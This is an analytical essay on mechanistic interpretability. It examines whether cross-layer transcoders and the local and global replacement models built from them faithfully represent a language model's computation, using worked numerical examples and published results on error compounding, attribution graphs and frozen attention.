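To score such cases, Weisberg divides a system's features (in the ordinary sense of the word) into attributes, such as its values and patterns of behaviour, and mechanisms, which are causal. The simplest version of his score, with equal weights, is the number of shared features divided by the total number of shared and unshared features. In the example, the CLT and the underlying model share all three attributes in the first three rows of the table. The underlying model's mechanisms are Copenhagen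 to Denmark and Denmark to krone, while the CLT's are Copenhagen to Denmark and Copenhagen to krone, so they share one mechanism and each has one that the other lacks.

If we only want to know how a network could produce these values, just the attributes count, and the CLT scores 3/3. If we want to know how this network produces them, only the mechanisms count, and it scores 1/3. Counting both equally gives 4/6, which is not the right score for either question. Weisberg (2015) uses the term "construal" for the scientist's record of what the model is for, and holds that the construal determines which attributes and mechanisms count and how much.

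Real CLTs also merge steps. When Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders to study the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced these to features in the first layer, so one missing feature is less likely to make a researcher lose track of the path. However, the per-layer version also showed a Copenhagen feature activating a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features reinforced each other. The CLT's graph omitted this interaction. The researchers acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the underlying model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

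Whether merging steps is an abstraction or an idealization depends on the claim being made. In the invented example, saying that information about Copenhagen raises "krone" by some route is an abstraction, because it is true but omits Denmark. It would be an idealization to say that the information doesn't go through Denmark, since that is false.

### Representation and computation

Olah (2025) writes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers faced this problem less with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders model representation, or what an activation vector contains, whereas transcoders model computation. Olah, who also worked on *Circuit Tracing*, writes that when transcoders became popular in 2024, he underappreciated how radical the change was.

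Olah argues that features in a sparse autoencoder are only a basis, a set of directions for describing activations. If each feature has a single meaning and together they account for the activations, they validly describe what the activations contain. They may be a poor choice for understanding the computation, but a researcher "won't be misled". A transcoder can meet the same conditions and still produce its output by a different mechanism from the original network's, and that mechanism may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Olah demonstrates this with a toy transcoder that memorized a repeated example, although the function it imitated had not memorized it.

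He also gives a reason to think the divergence is limited. Transcoders have to match the underlying model after every layer, and two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This argument is stronger for per-layer transcoders than for CLTs. In the currency example, a per-layer transcoder for the second MLP would receive (3, 3, 0) on the Copenhagen prompt and (0, 3, 0) on the Denmark prompt. It would have to predict 6 for both, and the simplest way is to read the Denmark entry, as the MLP does. The CLT doesn't have to read that entry, because its first-layer features can write directly to the second layer's output. Olah describes his note as very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

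His claim that a basis doesn't mislead is too strong. In mathematics, a basis gives every vector exactly one description. Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than the vector has entries, so several descriptions can be exact. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for "capital city", (0, 1) for "Danish" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Copenhagen". The vector (3, 4) equals 3 times "capital city" plus 4 times "Danish", but also 5 times "Copenhagen". Sparse training favours the single feature. A researcher who sees only "Copenhagen" on the list of active features might wrongly conclude that the vector contains no general information about capital cities, when any later component that reads the first entry receives a 3.

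Researchers have documented a problem of this kind, called feature absorption, in trained features. A specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover, so the general one fails to activate on them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. If a researcher has labelled it "U.S. cities", its inactivity on a prompt about New York is misleading.

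Features can also be too specific to reveal a general concept. The same team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no CLT feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. The number of concepts a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the size of the feature dictionary she trained.

Olah could reply that a feature with holes doesn't have a single clear meaning, so it fails his conditions. He might also class overly specific features as a problem of simplicity, which he considers less serious than unfaithfulness. He is right that the sum is not false, since 5 times "Copenhagen" is (3, 4). But people use these lists to infer what a model represents, and they can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. A transcoder adds another risk because it also implies what the layer would do if its input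 were different.

### The replacement as a model organism

Biologists study fruit flies partly to learn about other species. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think that interpretability researchers use replacement models in the same way. Researchers extend an explanation from the replacement to the original because they assume the two are similar. Šekrst and Geld say that people often question this assumption but seldom test it.

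Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that a fruit fly is a specimen of a wider class, from which biologists extrapolate to other members. Shared ancestry often justifies this extrapolation, since related species tend to retain the same basic mechanisms. Scientists construct a theoretical model, such as a set of equations for predators and prey, to be analogous to its target. By this standard, a transcoder is closer to the equations than to the fly, because researchers build it to resemble an MLP and there is no shared ancestry to support inferences from one to the other.

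A replacement model also has a much narrower scope than a model organism. *Modeling versatility*, by Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, explains Ankeny and Leonelli's (2020) distinction between an organism's representational target, the phenomena it can represent, and its representational scope, the other organisms to which results may extend. Results from fruit flies can extend to a very wide range of organisms, whereas researchers train a transcoder to imitate a single network.

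Sartori (2023) argues in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* that organisms do represent their targets as scientific models do. But he doesn't think general similarity justifies an inference either. The organism has to exemplify a property, and that property must map appropriately to the one biologists attribute to the target. In the currency example, mapping each CLT layer's output to the corresponding MLP's output works perfectly, but mapping the CLT's causal path to the underlying model's path does not.

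Levy and Currie describe another practice that fits circuit tracing better. Molecular geneticists who find a DNA sequence in one organism may look for it in another and check whether it does the same thing there. They use the first organism to decide what to look for, so their conclusion no longer depends on how similar the two are. Ameisen and colleagues use attribution graphs this way. They treat a path in the graph as a hypothesis, then change the relevant features in the underlying model to see whether the predicted effects occur.

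*Circuit Tracing* defines mechanistic faithfulness by whether the replacement and the underlying model respond alike to perturbations, and warns that matching every activation and output on a prompt doesn't guarantee the same mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld misdescribe this standard when they write that a CLT counts as faithful if its outputs match the original model's. In the currency example, the CLT would pass a test that compares outputs but fail a perturbation test that resets Denmark.

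Part of their criticism survives the correction, because a perturbation test still compares behaviour and can't distinguish mechanisms that respond alike to every change the researchers try. Šekrst and Geld also discuss an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced a "Texas" feature with one for California, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The features came from the transcoder, but the researchers observed the effect in the original model's output. Šekrst and Geld concede that the transcoder's predictions would tend to fail if it had misrepresented the computation. They conclude that this reduces the problem without removing it, because the researchers are still manipulating the transcoder's features. The result shows that Haiku responds to a change along those features' directions, but not that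 it normally divides its computation the way the transcoder does.

### The model and the graph

Researchers usually base explanations on an attribution graph, which represents the local replacement model. A claim about the underlying model's steps can therefore be wrong because the replacement computes differently from that model or because the graph misrepresents the replacement. In the currency example, an arrow from Copenhagen to krone would be correct for the CLT but wrong for the underlying model. The graph can misrepresent the replacement when, for instance, someone mislabels a feature. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 for a feature for sums that end in 5. That label implies that the replacement already has the result when it is still looking it up, and improving the transcoder wouldn't correct the label.

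Simplifying a graph can be an abstraction. The simpler graph leaves out detail, but it is false only if someone presents it as complete. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters on that prompt, so the researchers draw them as one group, called a supernode. They also prune nodes with little influence on the output. For another acronym, stricter pruning cut a graph from 236 nodes to 27 and lowered its completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, from 0.87 to 0.58.

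A replacement model also supports claims that a graph does not. Researchers can run the global replacement model on thousands of new prompts and compare its outputs and layer values with the original model's. A graph covers only one prompt and by default leaves out inactive features. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question concerns a familiar name such as Michael Jordan. This suppression may be essential to the answer, but the graph omits the suppressed features unless a researcher already suspects that they matter and adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", on which the features were active.

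## The global replacement model, in which every MLP is replaced

To run the global replacement model on a prompt, researchers look up the token embeddings and compute the first attention layer with its original weights, as in the underlying model. At each MLP, they add the transcoder's reconstruction to the residual stream instead of the MLP's output. The reconstruction differs a little from the true output, so the stream that enters the next layer is already slightly wrong.

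Every later step starts from this altered stream. Ameisen and colleagues do not freeze attention patterns, so each head computes new queries and keys and may produce a different pattern. The CLT's features also read the altered stream, although in training they read only the underlying model's, so training never penalized the CLT's outputs on streams that contain its own errors. One wrong activation can also cause errors at many layers, because a CLT feature writes to its own layer and all later ones. The global replacement model lacks the error terms that cancel such mistakes in the local one.

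### How small errors compound

The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT replaces 17 MLPs. Suppose the residual stream is a single number and each MLP doubles it by adding an amount equal to its input. Each substitute adds only 0.9 times its input, so it multiplies the stream by 1.9.

If we test each substitute separately on the true stream, it leaves the stream 5% too low. If we run all 17 in sequence, the errors compound, because each substitute after the first starts from a stream that is already too low. Starting from 1, the original reaches $2^{17}$, or 131,072, while the replacement reaches $1.9^{17}$, or about 54,800. That is $0.95^{17}$, or about 42%, of the original's value.

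Errors that make the stream too small partly cancel errors that make it too large. If nine substitutes leave the stream 5% too low and eight leave it 5% too high, the final value is only about 7% too low. Normalization also helps. If every entry of the stream shrank to 42% of its size, dividing by the overall size would remove the error. The harmful errors change the stream's direction, for instance by shrinking the entry for "basketball" and leaving the one for "football" intact.

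Other parts of the network can magnify an error. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and would have an activation of 1.05 on the true stream. If its input is 5% too low, the activation falls to 0.9975, which is below the threshold, and the feature contributes nothing. Similarly, an attention head that scores two earlier positions at 6 and 4 gives them about 88% and 12% of its attention. If errors change both scores to 5, each position gets half.

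### What the 50% figure measures

The global replacement built from the largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's top token on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts at random from the Pile, a public text collection, leaving out its books. To exclude what they call "boring" tokens, they kept only prompts on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with a confidence below 80%. One prompt, apparently from a patent, breaks off after "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled".

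Because of this filter, the underlying model is right on every test prompt, and the replacement is right on about half. The rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower. The filter excludes confident predictions, which probably lowers the rate, since it takes a larger error to change them. It also excludes the underlying model's mistakes, which may raise the rate, because those predictions are often uncertain.

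Reconstruction error averages about 11.5% across layers for the 18-layer model's CLT and 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku CLT. Both figures were measured on the original model's residual stream, so they don't include the compounding of errors across layers. If they are squared errors, as in the training loss, the reconstruction typically misses the true MLP output by about a third of that output's length in the 18-layer model and by nearly half in Haiku. The 50% match is for the 18-layer model only, and there is no reason to assume that a replacement for Haiku would do as well.

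Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish reconstruction, how well a transcoder approximates MLP outputs, from replacement, how well the whole substituted network approximates the original. They measure replacement by top-token match and by KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The two measures can rank replacements differently. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49% and the replacement gives them 49% and 51%, the top token changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the top token stays the same, but the divergence is 0.23.

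They add that researchers preferred transcoders to sparse autoencoders partly because transcoders diverged less from the original model's predictions at a similar reconstruction error. Replacements with similar reconstruction errors can therefore differ in how well they preserve those predictions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own corrections, they penalized both the error at each layer and the divergence from the original predictions.

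Despite its name, the commonly reported replacement score is a measure of reconstruction. It is the share of influence in an attribution graph that travels from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error node. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and the rest from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from the tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares rules for choosing which CLT features are active. With 360 active features per token, distributing them freely across layers gave a score 0.04 higher than choosing them separately within each layer, averaged over 100 prompts. These scores come from graphs that contain error nodes, so a score of 0.61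 does not mean that 61% of outputs would match the original model's if the error nodes were removed.

### Whole-network replacements in 2026

The clearest recent measurements of compounding come from vision. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, studied CLIP, a model that labels an image by finding the text most similar to it. CLIP's image network is a transformer whose tokens are patches of the image, plus a class token that gathers information from the patches and determines the label. The researchers trained CLTs on the original network's activations, then replaced longer and longer runs of MLPs, with no error terms. For the version of CLIP with larger patches, the share of images that it labelled correctly changed as follows:

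| MLPs replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| Last 2 | 61.20% | 80.58% |
| Last 5 | 62.08% | 80.44% |
| Last 9 | 54.84% | 75.36% |
| All 12 | 51.12% | 68.90% |

Accuracy did not fall most where reconstruction was worst. On CIFAR-100, the CLT reconstructed the earliest layers almost perfectly and did worst at layers 7 to 9 (numbered from 0). Yet replacing the last five MLPs, which include those three layers, did not lower accuracy, while adding the first three MLPs to the replacement lowered accuracy by another 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 6.5 on ImageNet-100. Errors in early layers pass through more of the network, so they have more opportunity to grow.

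The loss in accuracy also depended on the rule for selecting active features. On the version of CLIP with smaller patches, replacing all 12 MLPs lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy by 1.2 points when the CLT used JumpReLU and by 13.6 points when it used a different rule. On the version with larger patches, per-layer transcoders lost slightly less accuracy than CLTs when they replaced every MLP, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs were better at matching outputs in a language model.

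When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all 12 MLPs for the class token alone, accuracy stayed about the same. They suggest that the class token's reconstruction draws on many layers, so it is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. A simpler explanation is that the patches still pass through the original MLPs, and attention then carries the results to the class token. Either way, this substitution is much smaller than replacing every MLP for every token.

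Accuracy can also miss changes in a model's answers that agreement would detect. Replacing the last five MLPs raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 slightly, so it must have changed some answers. If it had corrected as many labels as it spoiled, accuracy would not have changed.

Replacing a small part of a network can be almost harmless. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), a transcoder replaced the second weight matrix of a single MLP in GPT-2 small. The loss on predicting text rose by between 0.0005 and 0.001, which corresponds to multiplying the correct token's probability by about 0.999. The CLIP results are a reason not to extrapolate from this figure to the whole network.

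The highest figure for a language model, which needs more checking, comes from Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026). In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, they studied how language models extract facts from a conversation, update a store of memories and answer questions from it. They report that for Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model they tested, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time, with a divergence of 0.0004. Changing a probability from 60% to 61.4% would produce about the same divergence.

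The result is limited by its few, narrow prompts, not by the number of layers replaced. The transcoders, taken from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, covered every MLP, but there were only 50 prompts for each of the three tasks, so 98.7% amounts to 148 matches out of 150. Each prompt ended partway through a fixed template, and in the updating task the only valid continuations were the commands to add, update, delete or do nothing. A replacement model could do well on these prompts and still fail on the varied passages that Ameisen and colleagues used.

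Mao and colleagues also do not say whether the test included error terms, but elsewhere they define their replacement model as having error terms and frozen attention patterns. A model built that way reproduces the original by construction, and the two mismatches could be rounding errors, since they ran their models in a low-precision number format. If the test did not include error terms, the result would be evidence that the transcoders are very accurate, at least on these templates.

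Whether the error terms were present affects their conclusions. In the 0.6B model, they found no features with a detectable effect on extracting facts or answering questions, and they cite the 98.7% to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the error terms were present, the test cannot rule this out, because even a useless transcoder would pass it.

In image generation, the most extensive replacement still leaves much of the network in place. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trains transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell, which turns random noise into a picture over several steps. The network has 19 blocks with separate MLPs for image and text, followed by 38 blocks that process both together. The paper's case studies use 32 transcoders, two for each of the first 16 blocks. Even with all 32 in use, the last three separate blocks and all 38 joint blocks are unchanged. In a full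 replacement, errors would also compound across steps, unlike in a single next-token prediction, because each step works on the picture left by the previous one.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a replacement for every MLP in a model that handles images and text, with the reconstruction errors as separate nodes in the graph. It refers to transcoders as "maintaining computational equivalence" with the MLPs they replace, which is true only when the errors are added back. There is less evidence for larger language models, partly because few open transcoders exist for them, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out.

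### Global weights and interference

Researchers can also study the global replacement model without running it, by reading the connections between features from its weights. Ameisen and colleagues call the strength of a direct connection a virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ that reads at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ that reads at a later layer $\ell_t$, it is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

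The sum is the total that $s$ writes to the stream before $t$ reads it, and the angle brackets denote the dot product with $t$'s input direction. If $s$ writes in the direction (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.5, 1) at layer 2, the sum is (1.5, 1). If $t$ reads at layer 3 with input direction (2, −1), the virtual weight is 3 − 1 = 2, so an activation of 0.4 in $s$ adds 0.8 to $t$'s input. The virtual weight excludes effects that pass through attention heads or other features.

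Virtual weights apply to every prompt, so together they might provide a general map of the replacement model, but many of them mean very little. Millions of features share the residual stream, and their directions can't all be perpendicular, so nearly every feature has some virtual weight on every later one. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many were to features with no clear relation to games.

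A large weight has no effect if the two features never fire together. To find the connections that matter in practice, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of co-activation. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. Suppose that a target has two possible sources. Source A has a virtual weight of 5 on it and source B only 0.5, and their activations on four tokens are:

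| Token | Target | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

A never fires together with the target, so its TWERA is zero. For B, the products of the two activations average 2 and the target's own activation averages 1, so the TWERA is 2 × 0.5 = 1. For the game-name feature, this correction removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee.

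The correction has its own problems. Ameisen and colleagues found that some connections with tiny virtual weights received high TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features fire together and much less on how strongly they are connected. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If a source feature has a large negative weight to the target and always prevents it from firing, the two never fire together, and TWERA gives the connection a value of zero even though the inhibition works every time.

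An alternative is to consider only features that are active in a narrow domain. When the team did this for addition problems with numbers up to 99, they found that most connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, connect to features for producing a number that ends in 5.

Unused weights are common even among the strongest. In a sample of 1,000 features from the 18-layer model's CLT, a significant proportion of the largest positive weights connected features that never fired together across about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues caution that they may have missed rare tokens on which those weights matter.

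An unused weight is a fact about the CLT. Each unit of activation in A would add 5 to the target's input, although this never happens on the text examined. A researcher who infers that the underlying model uses such a connection makes a false claim. The training data don't support that inference, because they contain no case in which both features are active. The underlying model may have some interference of its own, since superposition also relies on directions that are only nearly perpendicular, but an unused weight in the CLT doesn't show where.

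Leaving the weight off the map is an abstraction if the map is meant to show only the connections that matter on ordinary text. Claiming that the connection does not exist would be false even of the CLT, because an unusual prompt could activate both features. Both features could also activate when the global replacement model runs on its own altered streams, so a weight that was inactive in the researchers' counts may add to the model's errors.

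### A substitute system or a chain of approximations

For Norton, an approximation describes the target inexactly, while an idealization is another system that stands in for it. The global replacement model plausibly counts as another system. It accepts any prompt and produces its own attention patterns and answers, which researchers can record without running the underlying model.

A critic could object that the global replacement model is only a layer-by-layer approximation. Each transcoder estimates one MLP's output, so a chain of transcoders also produces an estimate. Physicists similarly calculate the speed of a falling ball in half-second steps, treating its acceleration as constant within each step. With the values used earlier for gravity and air resistance, the first step gives 4.9 metres per second instead of 4.78. The second step starts from that wrong speed and gives 9.56 instead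 of 9.33. Physicists treat these results as inexact descriptions of the real ball and don't infer that there is a second ball whose acceleration changes every half second.

Because errors compound, the accuracy of the individual substitutes does not determine what the assembled network does. In the 17-layer example, substitutes that were each 5% off produced 42% of the right value when they all erred in the same direction and 93% when they did not. Researchers therefore have to run the whole replacement to find out what it does. They then observe layer 10 responding to the replacement's own layer 9, an input that the original layer 10 MLP never received on that prompt.

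This reply is not enough by itself, because errors compound in the ball calculation too. But the physicist is guaranteed to get as close to the true speed as she likes by taking shorter steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, she gets 9.37. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger CLTs match more outputs, but nothing guarantees that the match will approach 100%, and the sparsity penalty works against it. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

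The stronger argument comes from how researchers use the replacement model. If they want only its predicted tokens, they can treat these as estimates of the underlying model's predictions and check how often they match. But the virtual weights describe how one feature acts on another, which happens only once researchers have assembled the transcoders into a single network. When the transcoders are used as separate estimates, each reads the underlying model's residual stream, and none receives another's output. A map of the virtual weights is therefore a map of a substitute system. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as a "connectome" of the replacement model that reveals the algorithms used by that model, "though not necessarily the underlying model".

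## The local replacement model, exact on a single prompt

To explain a particular answer, researchers need a replacement that gives that answer. Even the best global replacement model for the 18-layer model often fails to do so, because its errors compound from layer to layer. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects each error before the next layer reads it. They do this in four steps:

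1. Run the underlying model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the transcoder features from the residual streams of that run.
3. Subtract each reconstruction from the true MLP output, at every layer and token position, to get the error terms.
4. Assemble a model that uses the recorded patterns and denominators and adds the reconstruction plus the error term at each MLP.

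On this prompt, the first corrected MLP output equals the true one, so the next layer receives the true residual stream. That layer's features therefore have the same activations as in step 2, and its correction is also exact. The same holds at every later layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls the model local because its error terms and attention patterns differ from prompt to prompt.

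In practice the match is exact apart from rounding errors. For their image generator, Mazur and colleagues store a correction for the small numerical difference between the original attention outputs and those they recompute from the recorded patterns. They also freeze only the denominator in each normalization layer. These layers subtract the mean of a vector's entries before dividing, and because that subtraction is linear, they recompute it each time.

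### Why feature interactions become linear

In the underlying model, an early feature's direction can affect later computation nonlinearly. It can change the attention weights that carry its own effect to another position, so doubling its activation may triple the effect or cancel it. It can also change the normalization denominator that scales everything else in the residual stream.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators makes them constants. Features and error terms replace the original neurons in supplying the MLP outputs. The connection between two features is therefore a series of multiplications by fixed numbers, which combine into a single weight.

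Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2. An attention head gives the feature's position a weight of 0.8 and halves what it carries. The target's input direction multiplies the result by 4, and the normalization denominators along the way divide it by 2. The source then contributes 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 / 2 = 1.6 to the target, and would contribute 3.2 if its activation doubled. If several heads connect the two features, their contributions add up.

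In general, the input that feature $t$ receives, before its threshold, is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes from $s$ to $t$. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ is one edge of the attribution graph. Token embeddings and error terms enter the sum in the same way, with $a_s$ set to 1. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, compute all the edges into a target exactly with one backward pass through the network.

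The feature thresholds are the only nonlinearity left. If the target in the example also receives 0.7 from a token and −0.2 from an error term, its total input is 2.1, which exceeds its threshold of 1, so it is active. If the source's activation falls to 0.5, the total falls to 0.9 and the target's activation drops to zero. Mazur and colleagues therefore state that the interactions are linear only for a fixed set of active features.

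### Does an exact match rule out misrepresentation?

Someone might defend the graph as follows:

1. On this prompt, the local replacement model has the same residual streams, MLP outputs and final output as the underlying model.
2. The attribution graph correctly shows how the local replacement model arrives at them.
3. A model that matches a network in all these values on a prompt misrepresents nothing about the network on that prompt.
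4. Therefore, the graph misrepresents nothing about the network on that prompt.

Premise 1 is true by construction. Premise 2 is also true of the full graph, at least for the features active on the prompt, before anyone labels or prunes them. Premise 3 is false, because researchers define the error term as the true output minus the reconstruction. Adding it to the reconstruction therefore gives the true output, whatever the reconstruction is. The values match for a CLT with 10 million features, and they would also match for one with random weights.

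A simple example is a network that computes $y = 3x$. We run it at $x = 1$, where it outputs 3, and build two local replacements. Replacement A computes $2x$, so it needs an error term of 1. Replacement B always outputs −5, so it needs an error term of 8.

| | Network | Substitute A | Substitute B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before correction at $x = 1$ | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Error term | – | 1 | 8 |
| Corrected output at $x = 1$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
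| Output at $x = 2$ with the same error term | 6 | 5 | 3 |

All three give the same output at $x = 1$, but they imply different explanations of it. The whole output comes from $x$ in the network, two thirds of it in A, and none of it in B.

A causal claim about a single prompt is also a claim about changes to that prompt, because saying that $x$ produced the output implies something about what would have happened without $x$. A defender therefore can't set aside the result at $x = 2$ just because the graph concerns only $x = 1$. If we set $x$ to zero, the network gives 0, A gives 1 and B gives 3. The exact match at $x = 1$ is no evidence for a claim about such changes.

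A better defence is that researchers openly mark error nodes as unexplained. On this view, a researcher who uses A makes only the true claim that $x$ contributes at least 2 of the 3, and leaves out the rest. This defence works for A but not for B. Nothing in the network contributes −5, and 5 of the 8 units in B's error term serve only to cancel it. An error term can contain both contributions that the substitute omits and corrections for contributions that it wrongly adds. In a language model, a transcoder feature might wrongly add 2 to the score for "football" while the error term subtracts 2. The total would be right even though the edge from that feature to "football" was wrong.

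Ameisen and colleagues do not claim that an exact match guarantees the same mechanisms. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it farther away. This comparison is generous to the local model, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope as well as its value, while the error term matches only the value. For $y = 3x$, the Taylor approximation would have a slope of 3, but A has a slope of 2 and B has a slope of 0, so both give the wrong change in $y$ for even a very small step away from $x = 1$. A trained transcoder may get the slope roughly right, but that would come from its training rather than the error term.

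This is one reason to also test replacements without error terms. Shabalin and Piotrowski do so because they think a replacement model should be able to explain the behaviour fully on its own.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attention needs separate treatment because the local model keeps the original heads and their patterns instead of replacing them. This leaves no reconstruction error to measure, but the model omits the process that produced the patterns.

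Suppose an attention head reads from two earlier positions, whose values are 10 and 0, with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Its output is 8. A researcher then suppresses a feature, which shifts the weights in the underlying model to 0.5 each, so the output falls to 5. In the local replacement model the weights are fixed, so the output stays at 8.

Whether the frozen weights are an abstraction or an idealization depends on the claim. "Given this attention pattern, the first position contributes 8" is an abstraction because it is true of the underlying model and only omits where the pattern came from. The claim becomes an idealization if it says that the head would put out 8 whatever the pattern would have become, which is false. This error doesn't affect the result when a change leaves the weights the same. For example, if the value at the first position drops from 10 to 5 and nothing else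 changes, both models give 4.

An important word can look irrelevant in an attribution graph because the graph omits how attention patterns are formed. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows "National" having almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by influencing where the heads attend. If so, it would be wrong to conclude from the graph that the model ignores "National".

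In other cases the graph omits what a researcher wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it copied that word rather than another. Earlier work on simpler models explained more of this than the graph does, because it had identified attention heads, called induction heads, that attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

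The problem is worse when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. In another test, Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labeled A, B and C. It correctly chose B. In the graph, the answer comes from a feature that fires on tokens following "(B)". That explains how the letter reached the output, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers manually found three features that fire on correct answers and play a crucial role, but they could only guess how these affect attention.

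### Explaining where attention goes

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to recover part of what these graphs omit. Before a head converts its scores into weights, each score is a product of what is in the stream at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

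$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \dots$$

Feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $u_i$ at the query position, and feature $j$ has activation $b_j$ and direction $v_j$ at the key position. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, and the dots stand for terms involving offsets and reconstruction errors. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the expression in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

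For "Aunt Sally", the decomposition showed that the relevant heads search both for any name and, more specifically, for the name of an aunt or uncle. The "Sally" position carries the information that the name is an aunt's because earlier heads attend from first names back to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

Kamath and colleagues then weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where selected heads used them to compute attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The same change could not have any effect in the local replacement model, because its attention patterns are frozen. Frozen attention is therefore a distorting idealization for anyone who wants to know why Haiku repeats "Sally".

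They had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They think that when one head stops attending to a position, a later head starts attending to it to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Freezing also hides this kind of compensation.

On the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to positions where "correct answer" features are active, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on 1945 and adding them to another option changed Haiku's choice. This supports the earlier guess, but they could not fully trace how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

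The original graphs also add up the contributions of all heads, which can hide why two answers differ. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, fairly generic features on "banana" feed into the judgement, and they don't make clear why the answers differ. The answers differ because one set of heads carries the information from "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one where the heads compute their attention scores changed "Yes" to "No".

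Information can travel between two distant layers through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. To avoid counting them all, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans just one layer. But the effects that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, and may hold only for the prompt at hand. Two other designs limited the number of chains but accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

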